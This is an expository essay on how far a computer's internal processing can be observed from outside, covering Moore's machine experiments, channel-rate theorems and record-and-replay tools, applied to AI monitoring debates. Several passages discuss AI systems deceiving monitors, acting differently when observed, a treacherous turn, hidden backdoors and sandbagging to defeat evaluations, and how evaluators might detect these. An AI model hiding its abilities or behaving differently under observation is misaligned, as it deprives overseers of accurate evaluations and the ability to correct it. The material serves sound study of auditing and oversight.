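# How much of a computer's internal processing can be observed from outside

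## What it takes to watch a computation from outside

At each tick of its clock, a digital computer applies fixed rules to its stored values and any new input to produce new stored values. The *internal state* of a machine is everything it holds at one moment that, together with its inputs, determines what it does next. It consists of the contents of its memory and registers (small stores inside the processor, on which it works directly) and the point it has reached in its program. Very little of this state leaves the machine. What does leave goes through a *channel*, which is any path by which information gets out, such as a pin on a chip, a log, a screen or the text that a language model writes.

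Programmers have always had to work around the difficulty of seeing what a program is doing internally. People who audit AI systems now face the same problem, because a system's outputs may look fine even when its makers would not accept the computation behind them. Some writers argue that nobody will ever be able to monitor a sufficiently advanced AI, even with better tools.

### One register and one wire

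A processor that rewrites a single 64-bit register a billion times a second produces 64 gigabits of register values a second. A channel's *rate* is the number of bits it can carry per second, or per step of the machine. If the processor's only channel is an output line with a rate of 1 gigabit a second, the line can carry one sixty-fourth of those values, or about 1.6%. In an hour, the register goes through 28.8 terabytes of values and the line delivers 450 gigabytes.

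A faster line would fix only that problem. A real processor has many registers, plus memory, and a line that carries this one register perfectly still doesn't expose the others. That is a limit of *coverage*, the share of a machine's activity that an observer can access. Another limit is *reading capacity*, the amount of exposed material an observer, human or automated, can examine and understand in the time available. A person who gave each value one second of attention would need almost 32 years to get through one second of the register's history. Improving one of rate, coverage and reading capacity may not improve the other two, so it matters which of them an argument about monitoring relies on.

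The 64-to-1 ratio also overstates the difficulty, because it counts changes rather than information. If the register is a counter that goes up by one at each tick, an observer who knows the starting value and the rule can work out every later value without a line. For the same reason, a small log of a program's inputs can be enough to rebuild an enormous internal history. A gigabit a second, spread over a billion steps a second, is one bit per step. That is too little to report a 64-bit value, but it is enough to report at every step whether the value has gone over some limit, provided that a small circuit beside the register makes the comparison and the observer trusts the circuit.

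### Black boxes and white boxes

AI auditors usually discuss coverage in terms of access. An auditor with *black-box* access can only choose inputs and see outputs. *White-box* access also includes the system's *weights* and *activations*. Weights are the numbers, fixed after training, that determine how a neural network transforms its input. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a particular input.

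Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that recent audits of the leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access. They argued that white-box access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks on a system, interpret it more thoroughly and train it further to see what behavior emerges. They also described "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results rather than signals from the machine.

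The argument for black-box access, the weaker kind, is that it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit and that anyone can query an AI system repeatedly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum an auditor should have, and describes stronger forms of access as steps toward being able to rebuild the system from scratch. It also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the system behaves the same way when an auditor is querying it, which is one of the points in dispute.

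### Two claims, and the people who build on them

The first claim is that output channels are too narrow to convey the computation behind them, as the register above illustrates. The second is that reading a system's internal state disturbs it. Engineers call this the *probe effect*, a change in a system's behaviour caused by measuring it. Both claims are familiar, but people dispute whether they support a general conclusion about AI.

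Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes that step most directly. Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, defines monitorability as the capacity to observe, understand and predict an AI system's behaviour so as to identify advanced capabilities and unsafe impacts and intervene before they occur. His formal version runs as follows. Let *A* be the system, *I* its possible input states, *O* its possible output states, and *U*, a subset of *O*, the potential advanced capabilities. Then monitorability is the ability to supply an accurate mapping

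M(A) : I → P(U),

where P(U) is the set of all subsets of *U*. For every input, in other words, the monitor must name in advance exactly which combination of capabilities will show up. With ten capabilities in play there are 1,024 combinations, and the monitor has to pick the right one each time. Monitorability is high if the monitor can do this accurately and confidently for all inputs.

This demanding standard requires prediction, so an observer who received every bit of the machine's state, on time and undisturbed, could still fail to meet it. Yampolskiy's conclusion also varies in strength. In his abstract, he claims that nobody can reliably foresee *some* capabilities, which few people would deny. Elsewhere he argues that high monitorability is impossible for advanced systems, even when the monitor is an AI.

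Several of his reasons concern reading capacity. People react far more slowly than computers, the number of systems may outgrow anyone's ability to watch them, and thorough testing may come to take longer than training. Other reasons concern disturbance. A system that recognises that someone is monitoring it may deceive the observer, conform to what the observer seems to expect, or learn from the monitoring and become harder to predict. He compares this with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which nobody can know both the position and the velocity of a particle with complete certainty, and concludes: "You need to stop the system from learning to assess its state." This is only an analogy, as he does not derive a trade-off from the way computers work. Stopping a program, or copying its state and letting it run on, takes time and storage.

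Other reasons concern prediction. Large models acquire abilities that nobody programmed or tested for. A system might cooperate until it is strong enough to stop, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn. And some processes may be *computationally irreducible*, Stephen Wolfram's term for a process whose outcome nobody can learn without running every step. Irreducibility prevents advance warning, but it does not obviously prevent observation, since an observer can still follow the steps as they happen.

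The best-supported item on his list is a result by Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors, which are hidden features that let whoever planted them change a classifier's decision on any input by altering the input slightly. In the stronger version of the result, no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one, even with access to its full code. Here coverage is complete and rate is irrelevant, so the observer fails entirely for lack of reading capacity, and more access would not help.

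Yampolskiy's suggestions include keeping a complete log of a system's history, having AI systems monitor one another, and tracking how long a system takes to think. He worries, though, that a monitor capable enough for the job would itself need monitoring.

### The argument from the cost of inspection

The writer Forrest Landry starts from that worry and makes a more mechanical argument. Remmelt Ellen has summarised it many times, including in messages from November 2022 that he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ellen's immediate target is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what the parts of a neural network do, but he means the argument to cover any inspection of a machine's internals.

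1. Monitoring code takes more code than it monitors. A single unit of code can affect its surroundings in many ways, depending on what it is connected to, so tracking the effects of one unit takes several. Those units have effects of their own, which need tracking too, and the demand grows at every level.
2. Inspection takes time. The inspector has to detect a change, translate its effects into some common measure and compare the result with a reference value. This takes many clock cycles. If it takes a thousand, the register in the earlier example has changed a thousand times before the verdict on its first value arrives, and the consequences may by then have spread beyond what the inspector can correct.
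3. Pausing the system is no escape, because the inspector is part of the system. Pause everything and nothing is left to do the inspecting. Pause only the new code, and somebody must still establish that the running part, inspector included, has not changed since the last check, which takes an error-checker, which needs checking. Nor can the inspector learn all that the paused code would do without running it in contact with the rest.

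Ellen concludes from this that even a perfect reading of a system's internals would miss most of its effects on the world, because the computation is a tiny part of the physical interactions between the hardware and its surroundings. He argues that these effects are what matter for safety, and adds that correcting the faults an inspector can detect selects for faults the inspector can't detect.

The first step holds if "monitor" means "track every effect". It is false for a single named effect, because the comparison circuit beside the register is far smaller than the processor and still makes its comparison at every tick. The third step depends on whether the inspector is part of the system. Ellen has in mind an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities, that checks itself as it learns. An auditor with a separate computer, who stops the machine and copies its memory,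 is outside the system and can take as long as she likes. But she can't learn from the frozen copy alone how the code would have behaved while interacting with its surroundings. That part of the third step still holds, as does the delay in the second step whenever the machine has to keep running.

*Beyond Our Bandwidth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the general worry as one of "verification bandwidth": an observer who can't take in the data may be unable to tell two theories apart, even when a good enough test would reveal how they differ.

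### An auditor rarely needs the whole state

Hardly anyone wants to know a computer's whole state. An auditor, for example, wants to know whether a particular event happened. Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades as *diagnosis*, which means working out from visible outputs whether a hidden event has occurred.

In *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, Bollig (2026) gives a simple example. A machine emits the symbol *p* at every step, and at some point an internal error may occur that the observer cannot see directly. In one version, the machine emits one more *p* after the error and then emits *r* forever, so an observer who sees *r* knows that the error occurred. In a second version, the machine keeps emitting *p* after the error, and no observer can ever detect it. The two machines have the same hidden error and practically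 the same output rate, but the error is detectable only in the first because only there does it change the output.

In Bollig's third version, *r* always follows an error eventually, but the delay has no upper bound, so the observer is sure to learn of the error but can't predict when. Yampolskiy would not count this as monitoring, since he wants the warning before the event. An auditor of a system that can do irreversible damage might well agree with him, though an accident investigator would be satisfied with learning of the error afterward.

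The answer also depends on the property being checked. The term "monitorability" comes from this field, where it describes such a property. Yampolskiy cites *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) for the term but applies it to a whole AI system. A monitor can catch a violation of "nothing bad ever happens" the moment it occurs, but no finite stretch of good behaviour proves that the property holds. For "recovery events occur only finitely often", no monitor can ever reach a sound verdict either way, because whatever it has seen so far is compatible with both. Aceto and colleagues find a spectrum between such extremes, with monitors able to handle more properties when fewer guarantees are demanded of them. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) similarly argues that even properties classed as non-monitorable can yield monitors that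 check them in part.

This reply has two weak points when applied to AI. Bollig's observer can infer an error from *r* only because she has a model of the machine and knows that nothing else produces *r*. Nobody has a model that good for a large neural network. The reply also depends on the auditor knowing which property to ask about, but Yampolskiy points out that a system may have abilities nobody thought to test for. Diagnosis also has a dual, *opacity*, which means that an observer can never learn that a secret event took place. A system could be designed to have this property.

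### What undecidability settles

Another argument for the general conclusion comes from mathematical logic. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no procedure can take an *arbitrary* program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a program first runs another program and then does something unsafe. It does the unsafe thing if and only if the other program finishes, so a perfect safety-checker could tell whether any program finishes. This is Alan Turing's halting problem, which no procedure can solve for all programs. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al.) concludes that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent machine, on the added assumption that such a machine might run arbitrary programs as part of its work.

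In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge accepts the theorem but denies that it settles the matter, because an engineer only has to deal with one particular program. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers have formally verified operating systems, and a designer can build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. CSER concedes that a particular program may still be too complex to predict in practice.

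In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree that alignment, meaning whether a system does what its designers intended, is undecidable for an arbitrary AI. It is decidable for a neural network of fixed size with an input of *L* bits, because one can try all 2^L inputs and judge each output. But even for an input of 64 bits, or eight characters of plain text, this would take about 585 years at a billion tries a second. They prefer to build systems from parts that come with proofs, or to add a judge that replaces any unacceptable output with a safe default. The judge checks each output as it appears, which avoids trying all 2^L inputs, but someone still has to write it. A network that runs in a loop as an agent is also not guaranteed to stop unless the designer caps the number of steps.

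In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds to Melo and colleagues. He agrees that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe. But the search can be intractable in the worst case, and no algorithm can certify a safety property across *all* finite hardware configurations. He considers the second problem the important one, because a self-modifying AI keeps turning into a new configuration. Checking the current version gives no general guarantee that the next is safe, and if the check is repeated after each change, the new version is already acting before the check is finished. He argues that a supervising AI doesn't help, because any AI able to audit a general AI is itself a general AI and needs a supervisor.

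Even if all of this is right, it concerns certificates that cover everything a system might ever do. Undecidability doesn't prevent an observer from checking whether a system sent a file to a forbidden address last Tuesday, because that concerns one run of one program. The check requires monitoring that would have recorded the transfer and a log that can be trusted.

### Four questions for any machine

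The disagreement therefore turns on facts about particular machines, and four questions bring those facts out.

- **How much happens inside?** For the register, 64 gigabits of change a second.
- **How much gets out?** This has two parts, which signals reach the observer at all (coverage) and how fast they can leave (rate).
- **What can an observer reconstruct from it?** The counter showed that the answer may be "everything" over a channel that carries nothing, if the observer knows the rule. It may also be "very little" over a wide one, if reading capacity runs out.
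- **What does reading do to the process?** A wire that copies a signal may leave the computation as it was. Software that records events uses some of the machine's own time. An AI system that detects the observation may act differently because of it, which is a different sort of disturbance again.

The eight cases below range from a machine on paper to AI agents working in a laboratory. The machine on paper has only four states, so we can answer all four questions about it exactly.

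## A sealed machine known only by its outputs

In 1956 Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines". He borrowed *Gedanken*, German for "thoughts", from the thought experiments of physics. He wanted to know how much an experimenter can learn about the inside of a machine only by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs.

A *sequential machine*, in his sense, has finite sets of states, input symbols and output symbols. A transition table gives the next state for every combination of present state and input. The output depends only on the present state, which lasts until the next input arrives. Nothing about the machine is random. Any computer with a fixed amount of memory fits this description, with one state for each possible content of the memory, although the table would be too large for anyone to write out.

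In an experiment, the experimenter feeds the machine a finite sequence of inputs, records the outputs and draws a conclusion. In a *branching* experiment, she chooses each input based on the outputs so far. A *simple* experiment uses one copy of the machine, and a *multiple* experiment uses several copies that all start in the same state. The experimenter may already have the machine's transition table and need to find only its state. Her task is much harder if she doesn't have the table either.

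### Moore's four states

Moore's best-known example has four states, two inputs and two outputs.

| State | Output | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the experimenter has this table and one copy of the machine, and wants to know which state it was in before she touched it. If the output is 1, the machine was in state 4. If the output is 0, three states remain possible.

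She can easily tell any two of them apart. To decide between 1 and 2, she feeds in a 0. The machine goes to state 4 and the output changes to 1 if it was in state 1, but it goes to state 1 and the output stays at 0 if it was in state 2. To decide between 1 and 3, she feeds in a 1, which moves the machine from state 1 to state 3 (output 0) or from state 3 to state 4 (output 1). Either input distinguishes 2 from 3.

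But she has to pick one of these inputs to go first. A 0 sends both state 1 and state 3 to state 4. From then on, the machine will respond identically whichever of the two it began in, so no later input can reveal which it was. A 1 likewise sends both state 1 and state 2 to state 3. Since every experiment has to begin with a 0 or a 1, no experiment on a single copy can establish that the machine began in state 1. She might be able to identify one of the other starting states. For example, if she feeds in a 0 and the output stays at 0, the machine must have begun in state 2.

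Four states amount to two bits of information and the machine outputs one bit per step, so two well-chosen outputs could in principle identify the state it started in. But after the first input, the distinction the experimenter wants no longer exists inside the machine or outside it, so waiting longer doesn't help.

What she can find out also depends on which state outputs 1. In *Automata*, Calude and Calude (2002) keep Moore's transitions but move the output of 1 from state 4 to state 3. Each starting state then has an experiment that can confirm it. To test for state 1, she feeds in 0 and then 1, and only a machine that began in state 1 outputs 0 throughout. To test for state 2, she feeds in 0, 0, 1 and again looks for 0 throughout. But she still has to choose in advance which state to test for, because the first 1 she feeds in sends two of the three remaining candidates to state 3, after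 which she can't tell them apart.

Calude and Calude describe Moore's result as a discrete analogue of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and other writers later named the effect *computational complementarity*. Yampolskiy drew the same comparison for AI monitoring, but Moore derived his trade-off from the way the machine works. His experimenter disturbs the machine because she can test it only by giving it inputs, which change its state. The analogy fails if someone can open the case, because the machine was in one definite state all along and looking inside would reveal it. In quantum mechanics, as Calude and Calude point out, assuming such a definite state leads to a contradiction.

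### Copies and resets

An experimenter with two copies of the machine in the same unknown state can identify that state by feeding a 0 to one copy and a 1 to the other. If the outputs are 1 and 0, both copies began in state 1. Outputs of 0 and 0 mean state 2, and outputs of 1 and 1 mean state 3.

A reset button works equally well if it returns the machine to the same unknown state, because she can then run the two tests one after the other. A button that puts the machine into a standard starting state does not help, because she then knows its current state but can no longer find out its original one. Restarting a misbehaving computer before anyone has examined it has roughly the same effect.

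The useful kind of reset is often available for software. Anyone who can save a program's entire memory can restore it repeatedly and try a different input each time. Whether an auditor can do this with an AI system depends on the access its developer gives.

### Where the machine is now

The experimenter who failed to find the starting state can still determine the machine's present state. Suppose the first output was 0 and she fed in a 0. If the output is now 1, the machine is in state 4, whichever state it came from, and if the output is still 0, the machine is in state 1. Had she fed in a 1 instead, the machine would now be in state 4 if the output were 1 and state 3 if it were 0. A single input is always enough to identify the present state of this machine, even when it destroys the evidence about the past. The merging of states that kept her from finding the starting state makes the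 present state easier to identify, because it leaves fewer possibilities.

Moore proved that something like this always works if the experimenter has the table and every two states are distinguishable. For a machine with *n* states, some branching experiment that shows at most

n(n − 1)/2

outputs will determine the state at the end of the experiment. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Sort the states into groups so that no experiment showing *j* outputs can separate two states in the same group. For *j* = 1 there are at least two groups, since if every state showed the same output nobody could ever distinguish any of them. Each further output splits at least one group until every state stands alone, because if one more output splits nothing, then no number of outputs will. So *j* outputs give at least *j* + 1 groups, up to the maximum of *n*.
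2. Suppose *k* states are still possible. If all *k* were in one group, the other *n* − *k* states could form at most *n* − *k* further groups, making *n* − *k* + 1 in total. But *n* − *k* + 1 outputs give at least one group more than that. So some experiment of this length separates the candidates and rules out at least one of them.
3. Repeat this from *k* = *n* down to *k* = 2. The total is at most 1 + 2 + ... + (*n* − 1) outputs, which is n(n − 1)/2.

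Moore asked at the end of his paper whether anyone could improve the bound. Anatoly Karatsuba, then a student at Moscow State University, settled the question within a couple of years. Karatsuba (1960), in *Solution to a problem in the theory of finite automatons*, a note of three pages, lowered the bound to

(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 + 1

and showed that for some machines no shorter experiment will do. The saving is *n* − 2 outputs. That is exactly the number of times the tally above counts the same output twice, once at the end of a round and again at the start of the next.

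For four states, Moore's bound is 6 outputs and Karatsuba's is 4, while the example needs only 2. For a machine with 2^64 states, the number of values a 64-bit register can hold, Moore's bound is about 1.7 × 10^38 outputs. At a billion outputs a second, that would take 5.4 × 10^21 years, several hundred billion times the age of the universe, and Karatsuba's bound would shorten it by only 585 years.

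These figures are for the worst machine of that size, and some others are far easier to read. Take a 64-bit register that rotates by one place at each step and always shows the bit at its end. It also has 2^64 states, but 64 outputs reveal its entire contents without destroying them. Knowing the number of states therefore helps little in judging how hard a machine is to read unless one also knows how its states are connected to its outputs. Once the experimenter knows the present state, she can stop watching and work out the later ones from the table and her own inputs, as with the counter.

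### States that no experiment can separate

Moore's bound applies only if every two states are distinguishable. His machine would fail this condition if it had a fifth state with the same output and transitions as state 1, and a 0 took state 2 to state 5 instead of state 1. States 1 and 5 would be different internally, but no experiment, however long, could reveal which one the machine was in. The two states would be *observationally equivalent*, meaning that every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from either.

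Merging all the equivalent states of a machine produces its *minimal* machine, which has the same behaviour and no redundant states. Calude and Calude show that two machines that can simulate each other always have the same minimal machine, apart from the names of the states. An observer who sees only outputs can learn at most this minimal machine. If state 5 differs from state 1 because it holds a stolen password that the program never uses, she would have to look at the memory to find out.

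### A machine without a table

The experimenter is worst off when she doesn't have the machine's table. Moore's second theorem is that, for any machine and any experiment on it, there are other machines that would have produced the same results but that some further experiment would distinguish from the original machine. He concluded that "it will never be possible to perform experiments on a completely unknown machine" that single it out from all sequential machines.

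*Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains the idea of the proof, which is that the states and transitions an experimenter has seen may be a complete machine or part of a larger one. For instance, suppose she has tested Moore's four-state machine with a thousand inputs. A machine with about 4,000 states can count its inputs, behave exactly like the four-state one for the first thousand, and then output 1 forever. Her results fit both machines. A slightly longer experiment would tell them apart, but an even larger machine could match the four-state one throughout that experiment too. Testing more copies doesn't help here, because every copy of the larger machine also behaves like the four-state one for the first thousand inputs, and Moore's theorem explicitly covers multiple experiments.

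Fields concludes that finite observation sets a lower limit on the number of states a system has, but never an upper limit. He illustrates the problem with a Geiger counter. A cobalt-60 source of 100 microcuries at one metre and a caesium-137 source of 400 microcuries at two metres both typically produce a reading of 3 counts a second. An observer with no other instrument couldn't tell which source was in front of her, or whether one had been swapped for the other between Monday and Tuesday. Fields also argues that several famous results in quantum theory are special cases of Moore's theorem, a much more ambitious claim that isn't needed here. He stresses that the theorem doesn't prevent ordinary science. An observer can still propose a model of a system and use it to design the next experiment, but she can't prove from her observations that the model is complete.

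An upper limit on the machine's size lets the experimenter rule out the impostors, because they need extra states. Suppose she knows that the machine has at most four states and two possible inputs, and she has 64 copies in the same starting state. She can test every sequence of six inputs by feeding a different one to each copy. Any two candidates that agree on all these sequences will always agree, by the grouping argument above applied to two four-state machines treated as one eight-state machine. She therefore knows everything the machine will do from that starting state.

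Real machines have limited memory, but even a machine with very little can defeat the experimenter. With only 64 states, a machine can act as a combination lock that outputs 0 until it has received one particular sequence of 62 bits, starting from the first input, and that jams as soon as a bit is wrong. The experimenter would have about 4.6 × 10^18 sequences to try, each on a fresh copy of the machine. If she could read the lock's transition table, she could work out the combination in a moment. An auditor looking for a backdoor in a neural network faces the same difficulty if she can only test the network from outside.

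### Observers and what they can tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), an October preprint, reaches a similar conclusion about testing AI systems by looking at the limits of the person or program doing the testing. It represents every observer by a *partition*, which sorts all possible inputs into cells, with two inputs sharing a cell if the observer can't tell them apart. Its main assumption is that an observer's response to an input depends only on the input's cell, so an examiner who can't distinguish two answers must give them the same mark. One partition is finer than another if it separates everything the other separates, and perhaps more.

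Mahran's worked example has twenty possible solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The judge reads only the final answer, so her partition has ten cells with two solutions in each. In what Mahran calls the *echo test*, she sends each solution to the examinee and accepts any reply she can't distinguish from it.

An examinee that reads only final answers can pass on all twenty solutions by always returning the right number with valid reasoning attached. An examinee that also reads the reasoning can give identical replies, so the judge can't tell the two apart. But she can detect an examinee that misreads every 8 as a 3 if she tries both numbers, because it has to give the same reply to both and one of those replies will be wrong.

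In general, if the judge tests everything, a pass proves that the examinee draws at least every distinction the judge does, but not that it draws no others. Mahran also shows that no other test the judge can grade would establish more about the examinee's powers of discrimination. He separates these powers from competence. An examinee must make the distinctions a task requires in order to do it, but making them doesn't guarantee that it can do the task.

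Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, is the important case when the question is whether a model lacks some ability. Mahran proves that a model that draws every distinction a weaker model draws can, in principle, give the same replies as the weaker model to every input. Even a skilled evaluator who sees only the replies could not then tell the two apart. He concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks a dangerous ability must assume the model cooperated with the test.

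This is a single-author preprint, and its central step is close to being true by definition, since identical replies are identical evidence. That makes it hard to dispute but also limits what we can learn from it about actual models. The theorem establishes that a perfect imitation *exists*, but Mahran acknowledges that it leaves open whether a given model could work out the imitation, which would require knowing how the weaker model behaves. He also assumes that the examinee carries no memory from one test to the next, so the theory excludes a machine like Moore's, whose response depends on what came before. He concedes too that a system able to copy out its prompt already counts as drawing every possible distinction between prompts, so passing the echo test would be no achievement for most language models.

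If an evaluator treats a failed echo test as a sign of concealment and tests every input, she will flag every honest examinee that misses a distinction she makes, but she will never flag a concealer that imitates her own level exactly. A sensible precaution is to try any such detector on models known to be weak and honest, as well as on models trained to conceal.

Mahran's impossibility result covers only the replies of an unchanged model, so an evaluator can try altering the model. Tice and colleagues, whose experiments Mahran discusses, told language models to underperform and then added random noise to their weights. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the underlying ability. An evaluator can also check the replies against a source the model doesn't control, such as a log it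 can't write to. The replies can then mislead her only where that source would look the same whether they were true or false.

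## A program recorded and run again

An observer who knows a machine's transition table, present state and future inputs can work out everything it will do next. Usually she knows the state only roughly or can't foresee all the inputs. She then needs a channel from the machine, but it only has to carry what she can't predict, which may be far less than the full state. For simple systems, control engineers have an exact formula for this amount.

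### The data-rate theorem

Suppose a sensor measures the state of a system perfectly, and an encoder beside it sends a limited number of bits per step to an observer elsewhere. The encoder and the observer both have the rule by which the system changes and start from the same rough estimate of its state. How many bits per step does the observer need to keep the error in her estimate from growing?

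Take a system whose state is a single number that doubles at every step:

x(t + 1) = 2x(t)

At the start, she knows only that x lies between 0 and 1. One step later it lies between 0 and 2, so her uncertainty has doubled. If the encoder sends one bit to tell her which half of that range x is in, her uncertainty returns to 1. This repeats at every step, so one bit per step keeps her uncertainty steady and any higher rate shrinks it. With one bit every two steps, her uncertainty would grow fourfold between messages and each message would only halve it, so she would soon lose track of x.

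The bits are the binary digits of the starting value, sent one at a time. After 100 steps x can be as large as 10^30, and she still knows it to within 1.

A linear system with several dimensions typically has several *modes*, which are directions in which it multiplies any displacement by a fixed factor λ at each step. To follow such a system, the channel must carry more than

the sum of log2|λ| over all modes with |λ| > 1

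bits per step. This is the *data-rate theorem* for linear systems, which Kawan (2016), in *Exponential state estimation, entropy and Lyapunov exponents*, takes as the background to later work on nonlinear ones.

For a system with modes 2, 3 and 0.5, the sum is log2 2 + log2 3, or about 2.58 bits per step. The observer's uncertainty grows sixfold across the first two modes at each step, so she needs to know which of six equal parts the state is in. The third mode shrinks by itself and needs no bits, but it doesn't offset the other two, because extra precision in one direction doesn't reduce uncertainty in another. Two bits per step are too few, since they distinguish only four parts, and three are more than enough. The encoder can get close to the limit by grouping steps. Over five steps the uncertainty grows 7,776-fold, and 13 bits, or 2.6 per step, are enough to distinguish 8,192 parts.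 Writing out the state's three real numbers exactly could take infinitely many bits.

Kawan, Matveev and Pogromsky (2020), in *Remote state estimation problem*, put the general principle loosely: the channel has to outpace the rate at which the system "generates information". For nonlinear systems, that rate is the *topological entropy*. To define it, fix a duration T and a tolerance ε, and find the smallest number of reference histories, N, such that everything the system might do stays within ε of one of them for the whole duration. The topological entropy is the number of bits per unit of time by which log2 N grows, for long durations and ever finer tolerances:

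h = lim(ε→0) lim sup(T→∞) (1/T) log2 N(T, ε)

For the doubling system, N doubles with each extra step, which again gives one bit per step. If a deterministic system stays within a bounded region, *h* is exactly the smallest channel capacity above which an observer can follow it as closely as she likes (a theorem restated in Hafstein and Kawan, 2018, *Numerical approximation of the data-rate limit for state estimation under communication constraints*).

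This result is fragile in two ways. Hafstein and Kawan point out that the critical capacity becomes infinite if noise affects the system, because every step then adds unpredictable details at every scale. Topological entropy can also jump when the system changes only slightly. An observer who wants her error to stay proportional to her initial error needs a rate given by restoration entropy, which is never smaller than topological entropy and is often larger.

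A digital computer is an easy case because a log of its starting state and inputs is enough to reproduce its run, however large the memory is and however fast it changes. With *n* possible states and no inputs, it can follow at most *n* different histories, so an observer needs log2 *n* bits to learn where it started and nothing after that. Each bit of input can at most double the number of histories. For a computer, "noise" means anything that affects the program but isn't in the log.

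The theorem is about the rate of transmission, and it assumes an encoder that has access to the whole state and can pick the most useful bits to send. Moore's experimenter had no such encoder inside her machine.

### Recording the order of events

*Deterministic replay* means running a program again from its recorded inputs so that every internal step recurs. This is easy for a program that does one thing at a time, because the same input usually produces the same run. It is harder when several processes run in parallel and share data, because the outcome can depend on which process reaches the data first.

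Earlier tools logged the contents of every message between processes. LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey (1987), in *Debugging Parallel Programs with Instant Replay*, realised that most of this was redundant. A value that one process reads is a value that another process wrote, so the replay will compute it again. Only the order has to go into the log. Their method works like this:

1. Every shared object has a version number, which goes up by one each time a process changes the object.
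2. During the original run, each process notes the version number of every shared object it uses. A process that changes an object also notes how many reads of the old version there had been.
3. During the replay, each process waits until the object reaches the version in its notes. A process about to change the object also waits until the same number of reads have finished.

LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey tried their method on a program that searches for a knight's tour, a path on which a chess knight visits every square of a board once. The program's processes take pieces of the search from a shared queue, so no two runs are alike. On 16 processors, three runs took 18, 38 and 52 seconds to find three different tours of a 5 × 5 board, and produced logs of 12, 36 and 60 kilobytes. They estimated that the program logged 250 to 300 events a second, at four bytes each. The 16 processors ran at 8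 MHz, or 128 million clock cycles a second together, so at the higher rate the log held about one bit for every 13,000 cycles.

The replay's running time was within 5% of the recorded run's. The program's running time already varied too much to tell how much recording had slowed it. The method also wasn't suited to programs that respond to outside interruptions in real time, because it didn't record when the interruptions occurred.

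### What rr records

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built a more general tool called rr. It records ordinary Linux programs on standard Intel processors without modifying the operating system, as O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues describe in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017).

Recording works by drawing a boundary around the program and logging whatever crosses it. For rr, the boundary lies between the program and the kernel, the core of the operating system. The log mainly contains the results of *system calls* (the program's requests to the kernel, for instance to read a file) and the timing of events that interrupt the program. rr also intercepts a few processor instructions whose results vary from run to run, such as the one that reads the processor's time-stamp counter. Everything else inside the boundary follows from these inputs, so rr executes it again.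 With a few exceptions, the contents of memory and registers in the replay match the original exactly.

The hard part of replay is making each interruption arrive at the same point as it did originally. Counting instructions doesn't locate that point reliably, because the processor counts some of them twice. O'Callahan and colleagues found exactly one counter on modern Intel chips that depends only on the program. It counts completed conditional branches, the points where a program takes one of two paths. rr logs this count and the contents of the registers.

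They measured the slowdown and log size on a laptop with a four-core processor. The slowdowns are multiples of the normal running time, and the log sizes are after compression.

| Workload | Normal run | Recording | Replay | Log per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying 732 MB of files | 1.04 s | 1.49× | 0.72× | 19.03 MB |
| Compiling a large program | 20.99 s | 7.85× | 11.93× | 15.82 MB |
| JavaScript speed test | 32.73 s | 1.79× | 1.56× | 0.08 MB |
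| Firefox forms tests | 23.74 s | 1.49× | 1.01× | 0.79 MB |
| Network file server test | 31.75 s | 1.57× | 1.23× | 6.85 MB |

The size of the log depends on how much data a program takes in, and hardly at all on how much it computes. The JavaScript test keeps the processor busy but reads very little, so a log of 80 kilobytes a second is enough to reproduce it. The 64-bit register in the earlier example produces 100,000 times as much data. When a program copies files, nearly everything it handles comes from outside, and the log grows by 19.03 MB a second. That figure excludes the file contents, another 586 MB a second, which rr saves as "clones" that take no extra disk space until the original changes.

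Compiling is slow for a different reason: it normally uses several cores at once, but rr runs only one thread (one of a program's parallel strands) at a time. Confining the compiler to one core slows it 3.36-fold even without recording. rr has this restriction because two threads on different cores can reach the same memory cell at almost the same moment. The result then depends on which was first, and neither thread makes a system call that rr could log. With one thread running at a time, rr only has to record when it switched between them.

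Because rr runs only one thread at a time, it changes the timing of parallel programs, which is a form of the probe effect. Some errors can't occur under rr because they require writes to become visible to two cores in different orders. Others appear only if rr switches threads at a particular point. The log is therefore an accurate record of a run that might have gone differently without the recorder. Replaying it adds no further disturbance, and a programmer can stop the replay at any point and examine the program's state for as long as she wants.

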